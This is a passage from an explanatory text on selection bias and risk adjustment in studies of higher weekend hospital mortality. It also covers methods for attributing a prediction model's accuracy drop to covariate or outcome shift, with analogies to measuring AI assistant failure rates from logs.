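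A model that predicts deaths well has the same problem. Meacock and colleagues' mortality models had C statistics of 0.91 to 0.92, so they gave the patient who died a higher risk than the patient who survived in over nine in ten such pairs, counting a tie as half a pair. If each day of the example also included 1,500 young patients with broken wrists, all of whom survived, the model would rank every patient who died above all 1,500 of them and level with the 290 older survivors. Its C statistic on Wednesday would then be (1,500 + 145) / 1,790, or 0.92. The false Sunday excess among the 80-year-olds would be as large as before, because their records would still be identical.

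Researchers still publish weekend comparisons that count only admitted patients. *The Weekend Effect on In-Hospital Mortality* covers 13 years on an internal medicine ward in Slovakia, where the odds of death were 58% higher for weekend admissions before adjustment and 31% higher after it. The paper concludes that systemic factors probably contribute to the remaining excess. They may, but the same excess could also arise if patients were admitted more selectively at weekends.

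### Patients whom family doctors send in

Direct admissions fell by 61% on weekend days, but deaths among these patients fell by only 56%, so the death rate rose. Meacock and colleagues suggest that fewer patients are admitted directly because community services close or cut back at weekends, and that those who are admitted are sicker.

Subtracting the weekend figures from the weekday ones gives a rough idea of how ill the missing weekend patients were. If the 1,317 people admitted directly on a weekend day resemble a similar number of those admitted on a weekday, the other 2,087 weekday patients account for about 45 deaths, or 2.2%. That is lower than the 2.7% among weekend patients, but these were not trivial cases. A&E attendances and admissions didn't rise to match, so these patients didn't go there instead, and many presumably waited for a weekday.

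Hospitals might also treat direct admissions worse at weekends. To test this, Meacock and colleagues looked at the 6% of A&E attenders whom a family doctor had referred, who should get the same care on arrival as other A&E patients. Their number fell by 68% at weekends, and their adjusted odds of death were 17% higher. This suggests that the excess mortality is linked to the kind of patient rather than the route into hospital. It is weaker evidence against poor weekend care in general, because patients whom a doctor has already judged to need a hospital may suffer most when specialists are away.

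Combining the two routes also distorts the overall death rate. Direct admissions have the lower death rate, and they fall from 23% of emergency admissions on weekdays to 11% at weekends. The combined death rate is 3.18% on weekdays and 3.49% at weekends. If each route had kept its weekday death rate at weekends, 391 of the weekend patients would have died, or 3.30%. The change in the mix of routes alone therefore accounts for about two fifths of the gap.

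### Which diseases show a weekend effect

If selection causes the weekend effect, the effect should be largest for diseases whose admissions fall most at weekends. Roberts, John and colleagues (2019) compared 66 disorders in *Weekend admissions and mortality for major acute disorders across England and Wales*, using 14.2 million emergency admissions in England and 0.9 million in Wales between 2004 and 2012. They also counted deaths after discharge. These are some of their results for England.

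| Disorder | Weekend change in admission rate | Weekend change in adjusted odds of death |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral vascular disease | −58% | +49.4% |
| Lymphoma | −53% | +44.4% |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | −27% | +51.0% |
| Angina | −26% | +22.1% |
| Stroke | −12% | +11.5% |
| Hip fracture | −7% | +1.9% |
| Drug poisoning | +10% | −5.5% |

Across all 66 disorders, the correlation between the fall in admissions and the weekend effect was 0.70 in England and 0.47 in Wales. The fall in admissions and the type of disease together explained 65% of the variation in weekend effects in England, 40% in Wales, and 64% in the two countries combined. The fall in admissions accounted for nearly all of the 65% in England. Each estimate is noisier in Wales because the numbers are smaller.

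"Explained" is meant only in the statistical sense here. Admissions for a disease may fall at weekends because its specialists are away, and then the diseases with the strongest selection would also be those whose care worsens most. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that large falls in admissions could reflect reduced services. They count trauma as evidence for case mix, because admissions for most injuries rise at weekends and none of the seven trauma conditions had a large weekend effect. But trauma teams work around the clock, so the staffing explanation also predicts no large weekend effect for trauma.

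Selection explains the weekend effect less well for aneurysm. Aneurysm admissions fall about as much as those for angina, yet the weekend effect is more than twice as large. Aneurysm is also one of the conditions Bell and Redelmeier chose in advance because they expected staffing to matter. Roberts and colleagues found that weekend patients as a whole were slightly younger and had slightly fewer recorded illnesses, which doesn't suggest that they were sicker, although a count of long-term illnesses is a poor guide to how ill someone is on arrival.

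Another way to limit selection is to study only illnesses for which patients can't delay going to hospital. Card, Dobkin and Maestas (2007) did this in *Does Medicare Save Lives?*, which examines whether public health insurance for older Americans reduces deaths. They kept only "non-deferrable" diagnoses, those with the same daily admission rate at weekends as on weekdays. Equal rates don't guarantee that weekend and weekday patients are equally ill, but they make a stricter threshold for weekend admission less likely. Of the disorders in the table, hip fracture comes closest to meeting this standard, and its weekend effect is indistinguishable from zero. Stroke comes fairly close and still has a weekend effect of 11.5%, though people with mild strokes may wait until Monday.

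### Is the weekend effect a statistical artefact?

Meacock and colleagues wrote that the weekend effect "may be a statistical artefact" produced by looking only at admitted patients, and the evidence supports this cautious wording. When the paper came out, two of its authors made a stronger claim in a blog post, *The NHS has rushed to fix a weekend problem that doesn’t exist* (Sutton and Meacock, 2016), writing that the effect "is a statistical artefact".

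Even among all attenders, the adjusted odds of death were 3.7% higher on Sundays and 3.4% higher on Mondays than on Wednesdays, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. Admission decisions can't explain these differences, because the comparison includes the people A&E sent home. They amount to about 14 extra deaths each Sunday and a similar number each Monday. The overall weekend figure hides them because it averages Sunday with Saturday, which had no excess, and compares them with weekdays that include Monday.

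A shortage of weekend staff explains this pattern poorly, since Monday is a normal working day and Saturday isn't. People who put off a visit over the weekend may be sicker by Monday, as Roberts and colleagues suggest for admissions. Crowding is another possible explanation, since Sunday and Monday were also the busiest days in A&E. The adjustment may also be slightly wrong. The raw death rate was 0.97% on both Sunday and Monday, below Wednesday's 1.02%, and the excess appears only because the model predicted even lower rates for those two days.

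These effects are small enough that minor choices in the analysis can change the conclusion. Han, Meacock and colleagues (2017) report in *Variations in mortality across the week following emergency admission to hospital* that leaving out how patients arrived and who referred them raises the weekend odds ratio for all attenders from 1.010 to 1.013, which is just statistically significant. Counting only deaths in hospital matters about as much. In 2010–11, 81.3% of deaths within 30 days of a weekend admission took place in a hospital, against 80.1% for weekday admissions, and that difference alone would make weekend death rates look 1.5% higher.

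The word "artefact" also implies that the people hospitals sent home at weekends came to no harm. At the weekday admission rate, hospitals would have admitted about 970 more people on each weekend day, although recorded differences between patients account for roughly half of these. If one in a hundred of the 970 died because the hospital sent them home, about ten more people would die each weekend day. That would add 2.6% to weekend deaths, which is more than the whole excess measured among attenders.

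The study could have missed most deaths among the people who went home. It has no data on deaths outside hospital, and it may not include those who came back and died on a ward. For every day of the week, the published deaths after attendance divided by the published admissions equals the published death rate for admitted patients, so the published deaths include practically none among people who went home.

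This gap also weakens an argument that Han and colleagues make against the care explanation. They suppose that hospitals turn patients away at random at weekends and give worse care to those they admit. Deaths per attender could then stay level only if weekend attenders were at lower risk to begin with, and Han and colleagues find this combination implausible. They are surely right that doctors don't choose at random, but their reasoning about deaths per attender holds only if the count includes deaths among patients sent home.

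American research is mixed on whether a high admission threshold does harm. Obermeyer and Cohn (2017) studied older patients who died soon after emergency departments discharged them, and linked small increases in admission rates to large decreases in the risk of such deaths. This finding also has a selection problem, because a department that admits more of its borderline patients discharges a healthier group, so deaths among discharged patients fall even if admission saves nobody.

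Currie and Slusky (2020), in *Does the Marginal Hospitalization Save Lives?*, avoid much of this problem by comparing similar patients whose nearest hospitals differ in how readily they admit people. Among older people with breathing problems, they found that admitting a borderline patient had minimal effects on health over the following year. This supports the view that a somewhat higher admission threshold does little harm, but the study covers one group of illnesses in another country.

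### The denominator in an AI log

Operators of AI systems often learn how a case turned out only if a monitor flagged it, a user rated it or the session ran to its end. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 conversations a day and fails in 20 of them, and every user who gets a bad answer rates it. On weekdays 80 satisfied users also leave a rating, but at weekends only 40 do. The failure rate among rated conversations rises from 20% to 33%, while the rate among all conversations stays at 2%. Adjusting for the topic and length of the rated conversations would not remove the difference, because whether users leave a rating depends on how satisfied they are.

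Flagging cases for review works much like admitting patients to hospital. A team with fewer reviewers on Saturdays may raise the score at which its monitor flags a case. The cases that reach the reviewers are then worse on average, so the reviewers confirm a larger share of them as failures even though the system is the same.

Selection can also hide degradation. If slow weekend servers make people with long, difficult tasks give up, the sessions that finish are mostly easy ones. The failure rate per completed session may then fall while the service gets worse. A hospital's death rate has the same problem if it leaves out patients who were sent home and then died.

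An operator can look for this by counting how many cases arrived in each period and what share of them were flagged, rated or completed. If one of those shares changes between weekdays and weekends, a failure rate calculated only from that group of cases is suspect. Dividing by arrivals is safer, but only if the operator also finds out how the remaining cases turned out, which usually means reviewing a random sample of them. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 cases in a day and reviewers confirm 15 failures. They then check a random 90 of the 900 unflagged cases and find two more. Each of those two represents ten cases, so the estimate for the day is 35 failures, with a wide margin of error because 20 of them are extrapolated from two observations. This method can't count requests that people never sent, just as A&E records can't show who stayed at home because the family doctor's surgery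 was closed.

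## How sick weekend patients are, and how well records show it

If hospitals admit sicker patients at weekends, measurements taken on arrival should show it. National hospital records don't include these measurements, so three English teams used data from hospitals that store blood results or vital signs electronically. They checked how much of the weekend effect remained after adjusting for these measurements.

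### Blood tests in Oxford

*Mortality risks associated with emergency admissions during weekends and public holidays* (Walker, Mason and colleagues, 2017) studied 503,938 emergency admissions to four Oxford hospitals between 2006 and 2014. Within 30 days, 5.1% of patients admitted at weekends and 4.7% of those admitted on weekdays died. The researchers adjusted first for the information in administrative records and then for 15 routine blood tests, including markers of infection and of kidney and liver function.

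Only 271,465 admissions (53.9%) had results for all 15 tests. In this group, the risk of death relative to Wednesday was 1.11 for both Saturday and Sunday before adjusting for the tests, and 1.07 for Saturday and 1.05 for Sunday afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, the tests explained 33% of the Saturday excess (95% range 21% to 70%), 52% of the Sunday excess and 87% of the excess on public holidays. Walker and colleagues give only lower limits for Sundays (34%) and holidays (45%) because the upper limits exceed 100%, which means the tests could explain the whole excess on those days.

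Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. Complete results existed for 74.8% of the admissions that ended in death within 30 days, but for only 52.8% of the others. Walker and colleagues argue that this makes the tests look less important than they are, because the patients left out are mostly mildly ill and have normal results. Their argument is plausible, but nobody can check it without the missing results.

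The team had no staffing data, so they checked whether patients did worse when the hospitals were busier or fuller than usual for that day of the week, since hospitals fix their rotas in advance. None of their three workload measures was associated with mortality. This is evidence against overload as a cause, but comparing a busy Saturday with other Saturdays can't show whether Saturdays in general have too few staff.

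Public holidays offer a better test, because hospitals operate on holidays much as they do at weekends. If low staffing caused deaths, an excess of deaths should have remained on holidays after adjustment, but very little did. However, only 559 holiday patients died, and the range for holidays overlaps heavily with the range for Sundays.

The remaining weekend excess was concentrated among patients admitted between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., whose risk was 1.18 times that of weekday patients (95% range 1.10 to 1.27). A shortage of senior staff could explain this peak, because hospitals presumably have more senior staff at midday on weekdays than at other times, so the difference between weekday and weekend staffing should be widest then. Walker and colleagues reason that a shortage would not produce a midday peak because senior staff and scans are scarce all weekend, but this overlooks how weekday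 staffing varies over the day. Severity could also explain the peak, since emergency admissions fell at weekends only between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m., so mildly ill patients were missing during those hours. The peak may also be partly due to chance, since it comes from an exploratory analysis in which the test for variation by time of day gave p = 0.04.

### Early warning scores

Nurses in most English hospitals calculate a National Early Warning Score for each patient. They add up points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, temperature, blood pressure, pulse and consciousness, and for needing extra oxygen. Scores range from 0, which is normal, to 20.

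As part of the HiSLAC project, Sun, Girling and colleagues calculated this score for patients at a large Birmingham hospital (*Sicker patients account for the weekend mortality effect among adult emergency admissions*, 2018). They used the first full set of vital signs recorded within 24 hours of admission, which was available for 90% of the 163,128 emergency admissions between 2012 and 2015. Among these patients, the weekend odds ratio for death was 1.07. It stayed at 1.07 after adjusting for age, diagnosis, other illnesses, deprivation and the other usual factors. Adjusting for the score alone reduced it to 1.02 (95% range 0.96 to 1.08), and adjusting for both gave 1.04.

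The average score was only slightly higher at weekends than on weekdays (1.8 against 1.7), but part of the difference was among the very ill. Among scored patients who did not go to intensive care, 9.7% of weekend patients had 5 points or more, compared with 8.7% of weekday patients. About one in five patients with scores this high died.

Mohammed, Faisal and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of the level of sickness on higher mortality*, found the same pattern in 47,117 emergency medical admissions to four hospitals in the north of England. Adjusting for the score lowered the weekend odds ratio from 1.10 to 0.99 (95% range 0.90 to 1.09). A weekend effect of several per cent could therefore still exist, and the team say a larger study is needed.

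### Patients without a score

The Birmingham odds ratio of 1.02 excludes one patient in ten. With those patients included, the unadjusted odds ratio is 1.13. About half of the fall from 1.13 to 1.02 came from excluding them, and the rest came from adjusting for how ill the remaining patients were.

Many of the scores are missing because the intensive care unit still used paper charts, so patients who went there straight from the emergency department rarely had electronic vital signs. Sun and colleagues therefore treated everyone who reached intensive care within 24 hours as a separate group. Among the 12,908 other patients without a score, 4.4% of weekend patients died, compared with 2.4% of weekday patients (odds ratio 1.88, 95% range 1.47 to 2.40).

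The last column of the table uses standardisation to show how much this group matters. It applies each group's weekday death rate to that group's weekend patients.

| Group | Weekend admissions | Weekend deaths | Deaths expected at weekday rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 24 hours | 1,579 | 275 | 281 |
| Score 7 or more | 1,257 | 390 | 358 |
| Score 5–6 | 2,091 | 325 | 300 |
| Score 1–4 | 20,535 | 895 | 897 |
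| Score 0 | 10,467 | 164 | 161 |
| No score | 2,050 | 91 | 49 |
| All | 37,979 | 2,140 | 2,046 |

If weekend patients had died at the overall weekday rate, 1,899 would have died, 241 fewer than did. The mix of groups accounts for 147 of the 241. Of the remaining 94, about 42 come from patients without a score, who made up 5% of weekend admissions. Most of the rest come from patients with scores of 5 or more, where the differences could be due to chance. After the usual adjustments, the odds ratio for all patients was still 1.08 (95% range 1.02 to 1.14).

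It is unclear why unscored patients did so much worse at weekends. Sun and colleagues suggest that some were dying patients whom staff chose not to disturb, and who might have received end-of-life care at home on a weekday. Fewer unscored patients went home the same day at weekends than on weekdays, which suggests that the weekday group contained more people with minor problems. Staff may also have neglected some of the unscored weekend patients, since a patient who goes a whole day without a full set of observations may have received poor care in other ways. The usual statistical methods for filling in missing scores wouldn't help, because they assume that, after allowing for what is known, whether a score is missing is unrelated to its value.

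The other English study has the same gap on a smaller scale. Only 2.1% of patients had no score, but among them, 27.5% of those admitted at weekends died, compared with 15.0% of those admitted on weekdays.

An AI log can lose its hardest cases in a similar way. Suppose an operator uses a classifier to rate the difficulty of each request, and the classifier fails to rate very long ones. If the operator analyses only rated requests, the comparison between periods leaves out many of the AI's failures. It is safer to keep unrated requests as a separate group and compare their share and failure rate between periods.

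### Studies in which an excess remained

Duvald, Moellekaer and colleagues (2018), in *Linking the severity of illness and the weekend effect*, reached the opposite conclusion, that the weekend effect was independent of severity. They studied 35,459 visits to a Danish emergency department where nurses sort patients into five colours by urgency. After adjusting for colour, age, sex, other illnesses and earlier visits, they found that patients who arrived on weekend evenings had 1.32 times the comparison group's risk of death (95% range 1.03 to 1.70).

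The comparison group, however, was patients who arrived in the daytime on weekdays. Weekday evening patients also had a higher risk than this group (1.20), so the risk on weekend evenings was only about 10% higher than on weekday evenings. The difference between weekend nights (1.29) and weekday nights (0.87) is larger, but it is based on only about 80 deaths. More than a quarter of visits had no colour recorded. The study does not rule out a real weekend effect but provides little evidence of one.

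The choice of comparison group matters in the same way in *Impact of out-of-hours admission on patient mortality* (Han, Sutton and colleagues, 2017), which covers ten years at a hospital in Salford, near Manchester. Compared with weekday daytime admissions, the adjusted odds of death were 17% higher for weekend nights, 11% higher for weekend days and 9% higher for weekday nights. The odds for weekend nights were therefore about 7% higher than for weekday nights, a smaller weekend excess than the 11% found in the daytime. The records contained no measure of how ill patients were on arrival.

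The largest of these studies, *Severity of illness and the weekend mortality effect* (Bressman, Rowland and colleagues, 2020), analysed 10.4 million admissions to American academic hospitals. Among unplanned admissions, adjustment reduced the weekend odds ratio from 1.14 to 1.04 (95% range 1.03 to 1.05). With so many patients, chance can't explain the remaining 4% increase in odds. But the severity measure was based on age, sex and the diagnosis codes in billing records, which are much cruder than vital signs. *Weekend admission and outcomes in cancer-associated pulmonary embolism* covers one of the conditions that Bell and Redelmeier chose to test the effect of staffing. Among American cancer patients with pulmonary embolism, the higher weekend mortality disappeared after adjustment for severity, spread of the cancer and other illnesses.

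On balance, weekend patients are sicker on arrival than administrative records show, and this accounts for a large part of the excess deaths. The evidence is too imprecise to say whether it accounts for all of them. Adjusting for how sick patients are also has problems that more data may not solve.

### When a recorded value changes its meaning

Risk adjustment assumes that a recorded value implies the same risk in every group being compared. Making this assumption when it is false is called the constant-risk fallacy, and it can make adjusted figures more misleading than raw ones. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) illustrates the fallacy with two imaginary hospitals with identical patients and identical care. Each hospital admits 1,000 patients at each of seven levels of long-term illness, and the risk of death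 rises from 2% at the lowest level to 57% at the highest. In each hospital, 1,500 patients die.

One hospital records every illness, so the model expects 1,500 deaths. The other records many patients as less ill than they are, so the model expects 743. The standardised mortality ratio, which is actual deaths divided by expected deaths and multiplied by 100, is 100 for the first hospital and 202 for the second. The raw comparison was fair, but adjustment made the second hospital look about twice as deadly as the first.

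In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) defended the English ratios, which their own unit produced. They called the example extreme and artificial, and said the important question is how much poor coding affects real ratios. They are right about the example, but a much milder error could produce an effect as small as the weekend effect. If the second hospital recorded a quarter of the patients above the lowest level one level too low, the model would predict about 1,362 deaths and the ratio would be 110. A similar error in weekend records would look like a 10% weekend effect.

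Han, Sutton and colleagues warn that hospitals may record illnesses less fully out of hours. In their data, weekend patients had slightly more recorded diagnoses than weekday patients, 6.10 against 5.96 on average. This doesn't rule out less complete recording at weekends, because sicker patients should have more diagnoses.

A recorded value can also mean different things even when everyone records it correctly. If a hospital admits many people with minor problems as emergencies, "emergency admission" indicates less danger there than elsewhere. At the four hospitals that Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues studied, the share of emergency patients who stayed less than a day ranged from about 10% to 20%. In Birmingham, the share was 21.9% on weekdays and 17.2% at weekends, so "emergency admission" probably indicated a lower risk on weekdays.

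Analysts can look for the problem by testing for interactions, which means checking whether the link between a factor and death differs between the groups. In the four hospitals, emergency admission raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the national model allowed for, depending on the hospital and year. For long-term illness, the discrepancies shrank as the hospitals recorded more diagnoses per patient, which suggests that coding caused them. In Oxford, Walker and colleagues found no administrative factor whose link with death clearly differed between weekends and weekdays, which makes a large distortion there less likely. When there is a difference, the test alone can't show whether the records or the care caused it.

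Looking at actual and expected deaths separately also helps, because a hospital's standardised mortality ratio can rise either when more patients die or when the model predicts fewer deaths. In the second case, the records or the case mix need checking before the quality of care. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, separated the two for an English trust whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year.

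In an AI log, the length of a request often stands in for its difficulty. Suppose that most long weekday requests come from office software that attaches the same standard instructions to simple questions, while most long weekend requests come from people who paste in whole documents. A model fitted to weekday data would predict too few failures among long weekend requests, and the excess would look like degradation. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues suggest checking whether the same patient would get a different recorded value at another hospital. The equivalent check for a log is whether the same request would get a different value in another period. Its word count would stay the same, but its difficulty rating might change if someone had updated the classifier.

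### Diagnoses that depend on the day

Coding errors can also affect which patients a study includes. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* gives the example of two identical unconscious stroke patients, one coded as having had a stroke and the other as having fainted. Both would have the same blood results, so measured values are less prone to this problem than diagnoses.

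Li and Rothwell (2016), in *Biases in detection of apparent "weekend effect" on outcome*, measured errors in hospital coding of stroke. They used a study in which doctors tried to find and confirm every stroke among 92,728 people in Oxfordshire. Between 2002 and 2014, hospital codes listed 1,693 stroke admissions for this population, but only 1,055 (62%) were correctly coded new strokes. The codes were wrong for 41.0% of weekday admissions and 26.5% of weekend ones.

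Much of the difference came from people who had had a stroke earlier and returned for a planned test or procedure, usually on a weekday. Only 3.8% of patients with planned admissions died within 30 days, compared with 22.1% of those with confirmed new strokes, so including planned admissions lowered the weekday death rate. That rate was 17.5% among patients coded as having a stroke and 22.9% among confirmed cases. The weekend rate, calculated from the published counts, changed less, from about 18.2% to 19.8%. The death rate was slightly higher on weekends than on weekdays in the coded data and slightly lower among confirmed strokes, although chance could explain either difference.

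Adjusting for age or other illnesses can't remove this bias, because the records don't show which patients have the wrong code. Limiting the analysis to emergency admissions helps only partly, since 19.5% of weekday cases and 13.7% of weekend cases were still miscoded patients at low risk. Roberts and colleagues found an 11.5% weekend effect for stroke using coded emergency admissions, so miscoding may explain some of it.

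Li and Rothwell also reviewed 42 stroke studies. A significant weekend effect appeared in 68% of those using administrative data alone and 20% of those using clinical registers. The register studies covered far fewer patients, though, so they were less likely to detect a small effect. And the Oxford hospital had a round-the-clock stroke service, so the lack of a weekend effect there might reflect good weekend care.

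Scheduled test traffic in an AI log can have the same effect as planned admissions in hospital records. Suppose 1,000 real programming requests arrive each day and 10% fail. On weekdays the company's engineers also send 500 simple test requests, of which 1% fail, and the log labels these as programming too. The weekday failure rate is then 105 out of 1,500, or 7%, while the weekend rate is 10%. The service is equally good on both days, and comparing only programming requests doesn't help because the test requests are mislabeled. Someone has to read a sample of requests from each period and check the labels.

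### Adjusting for something the service caused

Hospitals often measure how sick a patient is only some time after arrival. Suppose a woman with an infection arrives on a Sunday and waits three hours for antibiotics. Her blood pressure falls, and a nurse then records a severity score of 7. If researchers adjust for that score, they compare her with Wednesday patients who were already that ill when they arrived. This error, called over-adjustment, leaves the harm done by the wait out of the results.

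In all three English studies, weekend patients may have worsened while waiting to be assessed. Walker and colleagues used the blood result closest to admission, which could be from up to two days later. Sun and colleagues could calculate a score within four hours of admission for 72.5% of patients, and within eight hours for 83%. In both Birmingham and the north of England, average weekend and weekday scores differed by no more than about a quarter of a point, so even a slight worsening during weekend waits could account for part of that difference.

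Mohammed, Faisal and colleagues raise this objection but consider it unlikely, because staff recorded the first score about 27 minutes earlier at weekends. However, the researchers measured the time from formal admission, and staff sometimes take the first score before that, in the emergency department. If weekend patients waited longer for admission, their scores would appear earlier even if nobody had seen them sooner. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that early care was as good at weekends as on weekdays.

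Illness can also get worse before the patient reaches hospital. Someone who can't see a family doctor on a Saturday may arrive sicker on Sunday. Adjusting for severity on arrival is right for judging how well the hospital treated the patient, but it removes part of the effect being measured when the question is whether weekends lead to more deaths.

Over-adjustment is especially easy with AI logs because they record so much of what happens after the first response. Suppose users give up on 2% of short conversations and 30% of long ones. On weekdays 10% of conversations are long, so users give up on 4.8% of all conversations. At weekends the first answers are worse and people need more follow-up questions, so 20% are long and users give up on 7.6%. Adjusting for conversation length would remove the whole difference, even though the worse answers caused the extra length. Adjusting for response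 time, number of retries or number of words generated creates the same problem. Adjusting for the text of the first request avoids it, as long as the user wrote that text before the system had responded.

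## A readmission model that lost accuracy: splitting the drop into parts

Feng and colleagues, whose paper supplied the terms covariate shift and outcome shift, tested a model that predicts whether patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. They trained it at a large safety-net hospital, which treats people whether or not they can pay, using four demographic facts and 16 diagnosis codes for each patient. The model's predictions were correct for 70% of general patients but only 53% of patients with heart failure.

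Both groups had the same model, so the drop in accuracy must come from the patients, their records or what happened to them after discharge. Feng and colleagues compared two groups of patients, but the same arithmetic works for two periods in a log. Below, "old" means the general patients or an earlier period, and "new" means the heart-failure patients or a later period.

### Deriving the formula

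Count a wrong prediction as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0. The average loss is then the error rate, which was 30% for the old cases and 47% for the new ones. Let x stand for everything the log records about a case, p(x) for the share of cases with that record, and L(x) for the average loss among them, which statisticians call the conditional loss. A subscript 0 marks the old cases and a subscript 1 the new ones. If Σ means adding up over all possible records, the two averages are:

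old average = Σ p₀(x) L₀(x)

new average = Σ p₁(x) L₁(x)

What links them is Σ p₁(x) L₀(x), the average loss that the new cases would have had under the old conditions. Subtracting this quantity from the new average and adding it back changes nothing, but it splits the difference into two parts:

new average − old average = Σ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] L₀(x) + Σ p₁(x) [L₁(x) − L₀(x)]

The first sum is the part of the drop due to covariate shift, because only the mix of cases changes and the conditional loss stays at its old level. The second sum is the part due to outcome shift, because it uses the new cases throughout and only the conditional loss changes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents the formula in this form. With only two kinds of case, it is the standardisation of simple and hard requests from the opening example.

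Covariate shift accounted for most of the readmission model's drop in accuracy. The model already did badly on certain kinds of records among general patients, and heart-failure patients had those kinds of records more often.

Feng and colleagues found the opposite for a neural network that predicts whether a person has public health insurance. They trained it on census survey data from Nebraska, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 66% when they applied it to Louisiana. Most of the drop came from outcome shift, meaning the model did worse in Louisiana even on people with the same records as people in Nebraska.

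The two drops are almost the same size, but the usual remedies differ. A developer would typically retrain the readmission model on the existing data, giving more weight to patients who resemble those with heart failure. No reweighting of the old data would correct the insurance model, so someone has to collect outcomes in Louisiana.

### Estimating the missing average

An analyst can get both averages directly from the log, but has to estimate the loss that the new cases would have had under the old conditions. With two kinds of request, a small table is enough. With 16 diagnosis codes, each present or absent, there are 65,536 possible combinations even before counting age and sex. Feng and colleagues had 3,750 patients in each group, so most combinations have no patients.

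One solution is to fit a second model to the old cases to predict, from a patient's record, how likely the readmission model is to be wrong. The analyst then applies this error model to the new cases and averages its predictions.

The analyst can also reweight the old cases to resemble the new ones. To find the weights, the analyst trains a classifier on equal numbers of old and new cases to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an old case an 80% probability of being new, cases like it are four times as common in the new group (80 / 20), so the analyst counts it four times.

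Feng and colleagues combine the two. They take the error model's average prediction for the new cases and correct it by how far off the model is, on average, on the reweighted old cases, where they know the true losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the error model predicts a 40% error rate for the new cases but is 3 points too low on the reweighted old ones. The corrected estimate is 43%. Of the 17-point rise in the error rate, 13 points would then be covariate shift (43 − 30) and 4 points outcome shift (47 − 43).

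The remaining bias depends on the product of the error model's mistakes and the classifier's mistakes, so it is small if both are roughly right. In simulations, as the amount of data grew, this method's 90% confidence intervals came to contain the true value about 90% of the time, while intervals from an estimate without the correction did not.

### Cases that occur in only one period

Reweighting can't create a kind of case that never occurred in the old period, and an error model can only extrapolate how the system would have done on it. The method therefore requires every kind of new case to occur among the old ones too, a condition called common support. Cases that were rare in the old period are also a problem. If the classifier gives an old case a 99% probability of being new, that case counts 99 times, so a handful of unusual patients can determine the result.

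To avoid this, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure outcome shift only on cases that are reasonably common in both periods. They weight each old case by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old. Cases that the classifier confidently places in the correct period get almost no weight, and no weight is larger than 1. After reweighting, both groups have the same mix of records, with each record's share proportional to p₀(x) p₁(x) / [p₀(x) + p₁(x)].

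The change in average loss is then the sum of three parts. The first is the change from the old cases to the shared cases, using the old losses, and it is one part of the covariate shift. The second is the change from the old losses to the new losses on the shared cases, which is the outcome shift. The third is the change from the shared cases to all the new cases, using the new losses, which is the rest of the covariate shift.

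That last part covers unfamiliar cases, which have losses only in the new data. Suppose an update makes an assistant worse at a kind of request that first arrives after the update. The method counts those failures as covariate shift, and the log contains nothing that could correct the mistake. An operator who kept the earlier version could run the requests on it to check whether the update caused the failures.

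### Crediting single features

A developer who wants to repair the model also needs to know which features matter. Comparing each feature's average between general and heart-failure patients is little help, because almost every feature differed significantly and many of those differences may have had no effect on accuracy.

Feng and colleagues treat the demographic facts as a baseline and divide credit for the change in loss among the diagnoses. They suppose that only a chosen set of diagnoses has shifted to its new frequencies, while the other diagnoses depend on that set as before. They calculate how the loss would then have changed for patients of each age, sex and so on, and score the set by how closely this matches the actual changes, with 1 for a perfect match. Each diagnosis's credit is how much the score improves when it is added to the set, averaged over all possible orders of adding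 the diagnoses. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value and use it to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Two diagnoses received most of the credit: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance use disorders in remission. This made sense to the hospital's clinicians because more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. There was too little data to tell which diagnosis mattered more. The credits measure how well a feature explains the pattern of changes across patients, not percentage points of lost accuracy.

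In the insurance model, annual income contributed most to the outcome shift. Feng and colleagues suggest this may be because the cost of living differs between the states. Different eligibility rules for public insurance would have the same effect, since people with the same income would then have different chances of being covered in each state.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use Shapley values to divide the drop itself. They start from a causal diagram of the data, in which age might influence vital signs and both might influence the risk of death. The arrow or arrows into each variable represent a mechanism that may have changed. They switch the mechanisms from old to new one at a time, estimate the loss after each switch by reweighting, and average each mechanism's effect on the loss over all possible orders. With only two mechanisms, cases and outcomes,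 this gives the same answer as Kitagawa's averaging.

The paper's main example is a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on patients from the American Midwest and applied to 250 patients from the South. The error measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). The score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age.

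Earlier work had found only small drops in this setting, so Zhang and colleagues created a larger one by removing some of the older patients from the Midwestern data. The 29.5% attributed to age therefore doesn't measure real differences between the regions. The result shows that the method can find a shift that researchers planted, but it can't confirm the 29.5% because nobody knows the correct share. When the researchers added more older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the drop shrank by 36.6%, somewhat more than the share attributed to age.

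### Testing for groups with large drops

Singh and colleagues instead ask whether any sizeable group of cases has suffered a large drop. To use their method, SHIFT, the user first decides how large a group and how large a drop would matter, for example 5% of cases and 5 percentage points. The user then uses part of the data to find the group that seems worst affected and the rest to test whether its drop exceeds the chosen threshold. The split is necessary because the worst-looking of many groups usually looks that bad partly by chance. SHIFT has separate tests for covariate shift and outcome shift.

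If a test finds such a group, SHIFT then looks for features that could explain the drop. This second test assumes that a change in one feature, or a small set of them, explains the drop, and it flags every feature for which the data do not contradict that assumption. With little data, the test can rule out few features and flags many, so a flag is only a lead to follow up.

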